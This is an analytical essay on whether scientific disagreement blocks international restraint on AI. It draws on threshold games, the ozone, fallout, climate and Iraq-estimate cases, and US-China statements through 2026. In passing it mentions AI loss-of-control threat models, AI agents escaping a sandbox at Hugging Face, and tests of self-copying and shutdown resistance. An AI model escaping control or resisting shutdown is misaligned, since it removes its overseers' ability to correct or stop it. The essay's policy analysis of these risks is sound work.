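Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information could help a group that did not know at first how much it had to contribute. Their 240 participants, in groups of six, started with $40 each and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group fell short of its target, each member lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the target was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a narrower range halfway through.

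Judged against a target of $120, 90% of the groups that knew the threshold succeeded, compared with 30% of those that received no warning about where it lay. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised success only to 40%. Narrowing the range to $108–132 raised success to 70%, though with ten groups in each condition this improvement was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given this narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost each player just $22.

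These were small games for small sums, and most of the players were probably students. They weren't rivals, since nobody gained when another player fell behind. The players also knew and agreed on the odds, whereas AI experts disagree about them. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies found groups did worse when they didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, while others found no significant difference.

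### Which uncertainty AI involves

The dispute over AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Experts who disagree about whether a loss of control would kill everyone or only do great damage are disagreeing about impact. Barrett's results suggest that this kind of disagreement does little harm to restraint, and the two-state model gives the same result. In that model, a state that thinks a disaster is equally likely to bring a loss of 9 or 29 should act as if the loss would be 19. But restraint is safe from this disagreement only while everyone accepts that the disaster would be severe. If some experts think it would be trivial, the average loss may be too low to deter anyone.

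Experts disagree widely about when AI systems will reach the threshold of being capable enough to escape. Some think it is a few years away, while others think no system built with current methods will ever reach it. Some doubt that such a threshold exists at all. The players in the games never had that doubt, because the rules guaranteed a threshold.

How much this matters depends on what governments agree to give up. An agreement not to build superintelligence at all only requires them to believe that the threshold lies somewhere beyond that line. If they instead agree to develop AI as far as is safe, each will be tempted to develop it a little further.

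Suppose disaster will come at one of the next 100 steps in AI capability, each equally likely, and each state would lose 19 units if it happened. Taking a step gives a state an advantage worth 0.3 units at its rival's expense. The first step carries a 1% chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.19, so a state that looks only one step ahead takes it, and its rival does the same. With each safe step, the remaining range shrinks and the next step becomes more dangerous. They stop after 37 steps, when 63 remain and the expected loss from the next is 0.302. By then they have run a 37% chance of disaster for advantages that largely cancel out. If scientists had narrowed the range to 60 steps at the start, neither state would have taken the first one.

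Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown could help narrow that range, much as early warnings did in Hurlstone and colleagues' game. The break-in at Hugging Face was a vaguer warning, because it showed that agents could get out of one company's sandbox but not how much more capable they would have to be before nobody could stop them. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings of climate tipping points may be wrong, too imprecise or too late to act on. Where the threshold remains too uncertain to deter anyone, they recommend that countries enforce restraint themselves, for example with trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

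## Earlier cases of restraint and expert dispute

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of governments holding back because scientists warned them to. It is one of four cases here that can test the claims that states need scientific consensus before they hold back and that expert panels should therefore hide their disagreements. Three of the cases are about restraint. The fourth, the US intelligence estimate on Iraq, preceded a decision to go to war, but it is the best evidence of what officials do with dissents they have in front of them.

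| Case | What experts disputed at the time | What governments did | Other causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone, 1987 | The cause of the Antarctic hole and the size of future losses | Agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals | Likely substitutes, industry support, trade penalties |
| Climate, since 1992 | Little about the cause, much about size and speed | Signed treaties while emissions rose | The cost of replacing fossil fuels |
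| Fallout, 1963 | How much harm small doses of radiation do | Banned all tests except underground ones | Easy detection, continued underground testing, the Cuban missile crisis |
| Iraq, 2002 | Whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | The US Congress authorised war | An administration already making the case for war |

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 three British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives the conventional account that these two discoveries spurred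 governments to act.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, nobody had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. The negotiators set the hole aside and relied on models that predicted slow, worldwide ozone loss, but those forecasts had also changed considerably. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 and at 2–4% in 1984.

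On the day diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol, a research aircraft flying into the ozone hole recorded a chlorine compound rising sharply just where ozone fell. The scientists announced their first findings two weeks later. Parson's *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) examines the major changes in scientific understanding that came after the treaty. Governments had agreed to a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons before the main scientific dispute was settled. Once it was, they tightened the treaty, and by 1990 they had replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

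Scientists did agree on a narrower point, that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. The political scientist Peter Haas thought this shared understanding gave them their influence. He popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who agree about what causes a problem, how to judge the evidence and what policy should achieve. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he credits such a community with gathering information, passing it to governments and manufacturers, and helping both form their policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people he had in mind. They include Rowland, Molina and Robert Watson of NASA, but also Richard Benedick of the State Department, the chief American negotiator. The scientists therefore had an ally leading the US delegation and did not have to persuade it from outside.

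AI has a network of this kind, since the same few scientists help write many of the joint reports. But Bengio and LeCun disagree about what would cause a disaster, so the field as a whole is not an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

Industry also helped bring about the ozone treaty. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how leading chemical firms, such as DuPont and Britain's ICI, shaped their governments' positions. The industry first opposed a binding agreement, later supported one, and then competed to sell CFC substitutes. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers had faced a domestic ban on most CFC aerosols since 1978, and they preferred a treaty that also bound their European competitors over more rules that applied only to them. The treaty restricted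 trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

All this meant that countries gave up little by showing restraint. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the benefits to the United States would be more than a hundred times the costs. In the two-state model, if the gain from racing alone is 0.1 instead of 1 and the loss from disaster is still 19, the restraint threshold falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A government that gives up so little by holding back can act even when the danger is very uncertain. CFCs also gave no country power over another. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of the chemicals it covers.

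### Climate

Climate scientists agree far more than ozone scientists did in 1987, yet governments have done much less. Skeptical Science's *The 97% consensus on global warming* describes two of the best-known measurements of this agreement. One study of 1,372 researchers found that 97–98% of those who published most actively in the field accepted that people are changing the climate. Another study of more than 12,000 abstracts found that over 97% of the papers that took a position agreed.

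The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate science for governments, has reported since 1990. Its first report helped to bring about the UN climate convention of 1992, according to *The limits of consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007). The convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did, but the US never ratified it. By the early 2020s the world was emitting over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

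The main reason is cost. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and no replacement was as close to market in 1992 as the CFC substitutes were in 1987. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. Most countries add so little to the total that their own cuts barely protect them. This is close to Tan's model, where the shared harm drops out of each side's calculation.

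The 97% figure also measures agreement about the cause of global warming. Scientists still disagree about how much the world will warm and how fast the seas will rise, so a government can accept the consensus and still think it has time. Governments might respond the same way if AI researchers came to agree that loss of control was possible.

### Fallout

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust that can settle thousands of miles away. This fallout became a public issue in March 1954, when dust from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists disagreed about the effects of small doses of radiation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, used a threshold model, in which doses below a certain level do no harm. Many geneticists thought that every dose caused mutations in proportion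 to its size, a view now called the linear no-threshold model.

In June 1956 a genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences sided with the geneticists. It advised that Americans receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from man-made sources by age 30. It also estimated that if nuclear testing continued at its recent average rate, fallout would add about 0.1 roentgens over 30 years, compared with about 3 from medical X-rays.

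The panel wrote that its members agreed on the fundamentals and differed over exact numbers. Six of them estimated how many harmful mutations would pass to the next generation if every American received 10 roentgens. Their best estimates clustered around 5 million, but they thought the true number could be ten times higher or lower. If harm is proportional to dose, testing at the average rate would have caused about 50,000 mutations. The panel's estimate of the fallout dose could also be wrong by a factor of five, so the total might have been anywhere from 1,000 to 2.5 million. A defender of testing could cite the report to show that X-rays did about 30 times as much damage, and an opponent could cite it to argue that 50,000 was a large number of people to harm.

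The range of opinion on the panel was probably wider than these figures suggest. In *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling*, Calabrese (2015) used the panel's transcripts and letters to argue that members' estimates had been "wildly divergent", and that members withheld the estimates for fear of undermining their recommendation, which he calls falsification. Calabrese is a committed opponent of the linear model, and the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on doses, though he states that they did not fund this paper. His charge seems too strong, because the panel printed a hundredfold range in its report and admitted that some geneticists found the calculation meaningless. But if he is right about the missing estimates, readers would have thought the experts agreed more than they did.

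The philosopher John Beatty studied the same panel in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). He describes scientists who had to choose between reaching consensus and accurately reporting how much they disagreed, and says that concern for their credibility and authority influenced the choice. They disagreed partly about what to count. *Of Epistemes and Insects* quotes the geneticist James Crow as saying that many members did not want to measure human welfare by its effect on Darwinian fitness, and that the report contained a compromise.

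The public version of the report was less accurate than the technical one. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, found letters from 1960 in which four panel members complained that they had never approved the public version. Staff of the magazine *Scientific American* had written it under the panel's chair, the mathematician Warren Weaver, in a hurry to publish on the same day as a British report. It described observable human mutations as "believed to be universally harmful", whereas the technical report had described "practically all" of them as harmful. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, called the stronger wording an "unpardonable overstatement". Calabrese and Giordano accuse the Academy of intentionally deceiving the public, though the letters are better evidence of haste. Even so, the panel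 members left the error uncorrected for years.

Scientists still disagreed about the danger from fallout when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. Some evidence had become more reassuring. In 1958 the panel member William Russell reported that mice could repair some of the genetic damage from radiation if they received it slowly. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors for international radiological* recounts that researchers in Japan had found no clear hereditary effects in the survivors' children, although Muller had expected any such effects to be too small to detect. The physicist Edward Teller dismissed the danger from fallout, while the chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists who wanted to end testing. The Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov calculated that each megaton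 would eventually kill thousands of people. Both American and Soviet scientists warned about fallout, as they did in the 1980s about nuclear winter, another disputed finding.

President Kennedy spoke about the danger of fallout before experts had agreed on how many people it would harm. In a televised address on 26 July 1963, he conceded that the number of children harmed might seem statistically small, but said that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. The argument assumed only that small doses do some harm, so it applied whether there would be 1,000 victims or a million. It would not have persuaded anyone who believed in a safe dose.

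Fear of fallout was only one reason for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors. The treaty also allowed underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Weapons development continued, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

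The ozone and fallout treaties are good evidence that states can hold back without scientific consensus. But no state in either case gave up something that it expected to decide a contest with its rival. An agreement not to build superintelligence would require a much greater sacrifice than either treaty did, and these cases do not show that governments would make it while their scientists still disagreed.

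### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. An agency that disagrees can add a dissent, or "take a footnote", in the words of Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser (White House transcript, reproduced in First Draft, 2006). The agencies completed the estimate on Iraq's weapons in October 2002, days before Congress voted on whether to authorise war. *Key Judgments* (King, 2003) reprints the parts that the White House later declassified.

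| Question | Main judgement | Recorded dissent | What investigators found after the war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | Yes, according to most agencies | State Department: the evidence was inadequate | It was not |
| Were its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium? | Yes, according to most agencies | Energy Department: probably not. State Department: far more likely for artillery rockets | They were for conventional rockets |
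| Were its new drones mainly for chemical or biological attack? | Probably | Air Force: more likely for reconnaissance | They found no evidence of such a purpose |
| Did it have chemical and biological weapons? | Yes, with high confidence | None in the declassified text | It had no stockpiles |

The dissenters were right about the tubes, the drones and the nuclear programme. A reader who counted agencies would have sided with the majority on the tubes, even though the Energy Department, which dissented, had the government's centrifuge experts. Counting experts can mislead readers of AI reports in the same way if those experts know very different things.

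The agencies made their largest error without any recorded dissent. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2005 a presidential commission called the intelligence community "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments". These included judgements on which every agency had agreed. A reader who took the lack of dissent as a sign of certainty would have placed the most trust in judgements that were badly wrong.

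Few members of Congress read the dissents. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* describes a survey in which 22 senators said they had read all 92 pages of the estimate before the vote, but a former congressional intelligence staffer was certain that fewer than ten had. Jackson, in FactCheck.org's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that 22 is too high, because senators would have been embarrassed to admit they had not read the document. Many senators relied on briefings or the summary.

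Those who did read it came to different conclusions. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, found it "pocked with dissent" and voted against the war. Patrick Leahy also read it and voted against. Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Joseph Biden said he had read it before voting in favour. Jackson doubts that more readers would have changed the result, partly because even the State Department saw signs of a limited Iraqi effort to acquire nuclear capabilities.

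*What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that President Bush had a one-page summary that mentioned the dispute over the tubes. Less than a week later, he cited the tubes in a speech as evidence that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear weapons programme. King went further in July 2003, telling Congress that the estimate "clearly states the consensus view" that Saddam Hussein was trying to rebuild his nuclear capacity. He then reprinted a text that contained the State Department's dissent on that point.

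The public saw even less of the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the secret estimate with the version the CIA released a week before the vote. The CIA had removed the dissenting agencies' names and most of their reasons, writing only that "most analysts" held a view. It had deleted the table of confidence levels and cut "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so that opinions were presented as facts. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised these changes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported.

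Better drafting might not have helped much. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (2008) reports that a draft of the public paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate it was supposed to summarise. An administration that has already chosen a policy has little use for a dissent, however prominent. The dissents were useful mainly to readers who had not yet decided and to later investigators.

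### The case for showing disagreement

The best-known argument for reporting expert disagreement comes from climate science. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18–59 cm by the 2090s. Its scientists could not agree on how much faster-moving ice sheets would add to the rise, so they left most of that effect out of the range. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that emphasizing consensus focuses policymakers on the expected outcome. They wrote that once governments accepted the basic science, understanding the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or downplay became just as important.

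A letter of reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC had indeed written that its range excluded the full effect of changes in ice flow and that larger values could not be ruled out. But readers remember a range more easily than its caveat, and officials who planned sea walls for a rise of 59 cm would have been relying on a number the scientists themselves considered incomplete.

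The negotiators in Montreal also set aside a question that scientists could not answer, but they could justify a cut in CFCs without knowing what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Anyone deciding how high to build a sea wall, however, has to consider the worst case. A panel can safely leave out a dispute only if resolving it would not change the decision. A government's decision on whether to build superintelligence depends on the probability of losing control, so a panel cannot safely leave out the dispute over that probability.

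*Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) proposes that scientists who cannot agree should publish a majority report and a minority report together. Dang argues that a consensus text tends to sink to the "lowest common denominator", and that a majority report alone hides the reasons for the dispute. Her model is the US Supreme Court, where the prospect of a good dissent makes the justice writing the majority opinion more careful. The *International AI Safety Report* has no such procedure.

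Dang expects minority reports to make it easier for scientists who disagree to work together. She describes a psychology project, the Many Smiles Collaboration, which promised in advance to publish any serious dissent. Its members found the promise reassuring and never had to use it. The US National Institutes of Health allowed minority statements in a programme that produced more than 160 reports on disputed medical questions between 1977 and 2013, but only three included one. That could mean the experts usually agreed, or that few of those who disagreed wanted to say so. Critics worry that minority reports would give fringe views a platform. Dang answers that a panel whose members respond to reasons is unlikely to produce a fringe report, which makes the choice of members very important. A panel on AI would probably face a different problem, since whichever side was in the minority could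 include a Turing Award winner.

The Iraq estimate had much of what Dang recommends, including named dissenters and their reasons. It shows that a minority report can preserve a correct view but is of little use if the summary omits that view.

### Calibrated language

The IPCC addresses the problem with a fixed vocabulary, often called calibrated language. Its writers state how likely an outcome is separately from how sure they are of that judgement.

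They grade their confidence from very low to very high, based on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts and studies (low, medium or high). Robust evidence and high agreement together justify very high confidence. For likelihood, they use words with fixed meanings. The table shows some of these words and what each would mean for a government whose restraint threshold was 5%.

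| Term | Probability | For a government with a 5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Below the threshold |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Could be on either side |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Could be on either side |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Above the threshold |
| Likely | 66–100% | Above the threshold |

These words would be much better than "some experts", but they are coarsest at low probabilities, where a government thinking about loss of control needs the most detail. A 2% danger and a 30% danger both count as "unlikely", although they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A panel that adopted this scale for AI would have to divide the bottom third much more finely.

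The confidence scale might be more useful. A panel could report limited evidence and low agreement on the probability of losing control, which would distinguish gaps in the research from disagreement among researchers. The panel would then have little basis for giving a likelihood, because IPCC writers normally give one only when their confidence is fairly high. The IPCC has warned governments without one. In its 2021 report, it wrote that a rise in sea level approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and labelled this low confidence. Many AI sceptics could probably agree to a similar statement about loss of control, which in Lohn's terms would report high Plausibility without claiming high Belief.

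Calibrated language depends on the judgement of the people who use it. The Iraq estimate listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high confidence" in its own table of confidence levels.

### The case against full openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent with the public. Most people cannot check a scientific claim for themselves, so they have to judge whether the institution behind it is reliable, and many have a mistaken idea of how reliable science works. They may expect experts to agree on everything and behave impeccably. If they then see the ordinary arguments and compromises behind a sound report, they may wrongly conclude that it is unsound, in which case openness would have left them with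 fewer true beliefs.

This is a serious argument, and some of the experiments on readers support it. But it applies only when the scientists are right and the public would misread the dispute. John's example is climate change, where nearly all experts agree about the cause and the visible quarrels are mostly about details. With AI, experts disagree about whether the danger exists, so a reader who concludes that they have not settled the matter is right.

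Moore (2018) replies that experts often distrust lay people with little reason. He cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that the news would drive patients to suicide. Scientists who expect the public to panic or lose faith may be making the same mistake. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts that openness about bad news lowers trust, but recommends teaching people that science is fallible instead of giving them only good news.

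Concealment also does more damage if it is discovered. The White House declassified parts of the Iraq estimate nine months after the vote, and anyone could then see what the CIA had removed. The geneticists' private letters became public after about sixty years, and opponents of the linear model now use them to demand that the Academy withdraw the 1956 report. Later expert panels have largely upheld the linear model for radiation protection, so the geneticists may have damaged a defensible conclusion by using concealment to protect it.

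Rival governments would be even harder to mislead than the public. Scientists from both the United States and China sit on the UN's AI panel, and either government could ask its own scientists what the members had argued about. If the panel hid a dispute, the two governments could still learn of it privately, but neither could be sure how much the other knew.

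## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

American and Chinese leaders have both talked about keeping AI under human control, but neither side can safely assume the other means it. A government might say this because it fears losing control of AI and wants an agreement, or it might have no such fear and want to look responsible or slow its rival down.

A statement is good evidence of fear only if a government without that fear would be unlikely to make it. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing fears a loss of control. It also thinks Beijing would be 95% likely to call for human control of AI if it had this fear and 80% likely if it did not, because making the call requires no sacrifice. By Bayes' theorem, hearing the call should raise Washington's estimate from 50% to about 54%. Suppose instead that Beijing halts one of its own leading AI projects, and Washington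 thinks a fearful government would be 20% likely to do this and an unafraid one 1% likely. Washington's estimate should then rise from 50% to about 95%. If Beijing halts nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 45%, since most fearful governments would not stop alone either.

These figures are invented, but they show why speeches do little to encourage restraint. In the earlier two-state model, a state that put the danger at 10% had to be 73% sure its rival would hold back. Denials are also weak evidence, because a president who privately feared AI might play down the danger to reassure investors or avoid looking weak.

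### Beijing's words and rules

China's most explicit official text on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which state cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025. It does not rule out that AI could one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The first version, from 2024, had a similar warning, and the second added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. In Lohn's terms, the framework gives the danger some Plausibility but little Belief. It is not binding. It also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so counting the phrase's appearances would exaggerate Beijing's concern about rogue AI.

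Xi Jinping has said at least three times that AI should stay under human control. Veiga reports that he warned a conference in July 2026 of the need to keep AI from evading human control. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he asked for closer communication and coordination on AI safety for the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

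This is clearly settled policy, but it is hard to tell exactly what the policy is. "Human control" could mean keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, or keeping a superintelligence obedient. Chinese officials have also long called technology "secure and controllable" to mean that it does not depend on foreign suppliers.

China's binding AI rules are mostly about issues other than loss of control. Under measures adopted in 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must control its output, and many must pass a security assessment. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for monitoring and assessing AI risks. None of these rules stops a company from training a more capable model. The Chinese government can impose heavy restrictions on its technology companies,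 so a limit on training would be much stronger evidence than another speech that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

China's spending also favours rapid adoption. A state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan began work in January 2025, and the government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, aims for AI agents and similar applications to be in use almost everywhere by 2030. A government can spread today's AI through its factories and still fear a superintelligence that nobody has built, so the plan doesn't directly contradict Xi's words. But it increases the risk of passive loss of control.

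China has also let its companies publish the weights of their best models, the numbers needed to run a copy. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that expected the next generation of models to escape control would have good reason to stop companies from publishing them. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) instead praises Chinese open models as an important force in AI worldwide.

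The university does not speak for the government, but its article shows how an influential Chinese institution read the UN panel's Preliminary Report. The article credits the panel with "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues. It lists loss of control, cyberattacks and unclear responsibility among the problems that agents could cause, and describes AI's risks as manageable. It concludes that governments should neither wait until problems are fully exposed nor act hastily without shared evidence. A Chinese official who relied on this summary would not learn that scientists disagree about how likely loss of control is.

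### Washington's reversals

American policy has changed much more than Chinese policy. In November 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of unintended problems in controlling AI. Days earlier, President Biden had issued an executive order that required companies to report on their most powerful models, which it defined partly by their ability to evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Unlike China, the United States did not sign the summit's statement.

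Washington turned down three more texts or bodies in February 2026. The first was a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Pande (2026) reports in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. China also refused, despite Xi's support for human control. Both countries had endorsed a similar text in 2023.

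The second was the UN's scientific panel. The General Assembly approved its forty members by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". She also objected to the UN trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Because both objections were about power and the panel had not yet published anything, the vote reveals little about what Washington thought of the science. China also risked little by voting in favour, because the panel may not examine military AI.

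The third was the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Washington backed the 2025 edition but is absent from the 2026 list of nominating countries, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report. Its reason is unclear, but the most likely explanation is a general withdrawal from international bodies, which Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes. If so, different wording on loss of control would probably not have changed its decision.

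Some American agencies have come closer to sharing the scientists' concerns. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that people poorly understand how frontier systems work and cannot easily predict what they will do. Both points are main premises of the argument that AI could escape human control. The plan also recommends research on interpreting and controlling these systems. But the dangers it says the government should test for are cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, not loss of control.

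The State Department had earlier paid a company, Gladstone AI, for an assessment that went much further. The report, published in 2024, warned that loss of control could threaten humanity with extinction. It carried a disclaimer that its views were not the government's, so it shows only that some officials thought the question was worth paying someone to study.

### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

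On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". In another post that day, quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The two posts are hard to reconcile, because needing a guardrail implies some risk. Veiga reports that Trump had acknowledged a need for some regulation the day before.

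Trump was milder in November. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's risks needed careful management, but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development. The same day, he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least minimum guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

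A Chinese analyst could fairly conclude from this that Trump does not believe in an AI takeover but accepts that AI can do harm. It would be riskier to conclude that the whole American government agrees with him, since the president, his Treasury secretary and his Action Plan use noticeably different language about it.

### The reasons officials give

The officials quoted here gave reasons other than expert disagreement when they explained why they would not act, which suggests that disagreement is not the main obstacle to restraint.

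Competition with China comes up most often. The Associated Press quotes Trump as writing that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thus treats the danger of AI as a reason to go faster.

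American officials also distrust the companies that issue the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Trump boasted in September 2026 that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but if the rules really would bankrupt the companies, greed is a poor explanation for why they want them.

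Chinese officials have reason to suspect the United States of using safety as a cover for holding back Chinese AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, Beijing opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI. It also complains that American export controls hold back its companies. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Amodei's plan for democratic countries to agree on limits first could easily look to Beijing like a way for those countries to lock in their lead. Krasodomski warns against using Anthropic's alarm as cover for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

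None of these officials argued that governments should wait because scientists disagree. Sacks came closest in August 2025, when he wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong because AI had not taken off as fast as they predicted. But he was claiming that one side had lost the argument, not that it was unresolved, and within about a year METR's measurements and OpenAI's incidents had made that claim much harder to defend. The officials' silence on scientific disagreement is only weak evidence that it does no harm. An official might cite it in a private briefing, or might never have taken the danger seriously because some famous scientists do not.

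Trump's record on climate change suggests that scientific agreement would not have changed his mind about AI. He has repeatedly called global warming a hoax, although nearly all climate scientists accept it, and in 2012 he wrote that the Chinese had invented the concept to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. His complaint about AI is similar. Other leaders and Trump's own advisers might respond better to a consensus, but anyone who argues that scientific agreement is enough to produce restraint has to explain why agreement on climate change had so little effect in Washington.

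### Expert opinion or national interest

The American reversal of January 2025 is the clearest test of whether policy followed the experts. Bengio's teams described expert opinion as deeply divided in both May 2024 and January 2025. The election of a new president, rather than any change in the science, explains why Washington dropped its reporting rules between those two dates. The new president changed the official American view of the risk far more than any study had.

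The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. At their September summit, after the summer's incidents and the warnings from Amodei and Altman, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to restart talks on AI, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Trump dismissed the warnings ten days before the summit. The incidents may have influenced the agenda more than the decision to hold talks.

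The UN panel published its first scientific findings in July, but this shared report did not bring Washington and Beijing together either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving apart over the same weeks.

China's position fits its interests as well as its fears. Beijing gives up little by calling for human control, and the call appeals to the many governments that voted for the UN panel and makes the United States look reckless. The leading state is also likely to lose more from any rule that slows everyone down, which would explain why the United States resists guardrails and China praises them. But Roussel and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, that the state ahead is more willing to pause. The model may be wrong, or the two governments may not be talking about a pause, since Xi's calls for control have not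 included an offer to stop any AI development.

China's modest purchases of American chips are not restraint either. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply.

### Talks between the two governments

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views |
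| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to restart talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Undefined guardrails and human involvement in military decisions, according to Trump and Bessent |

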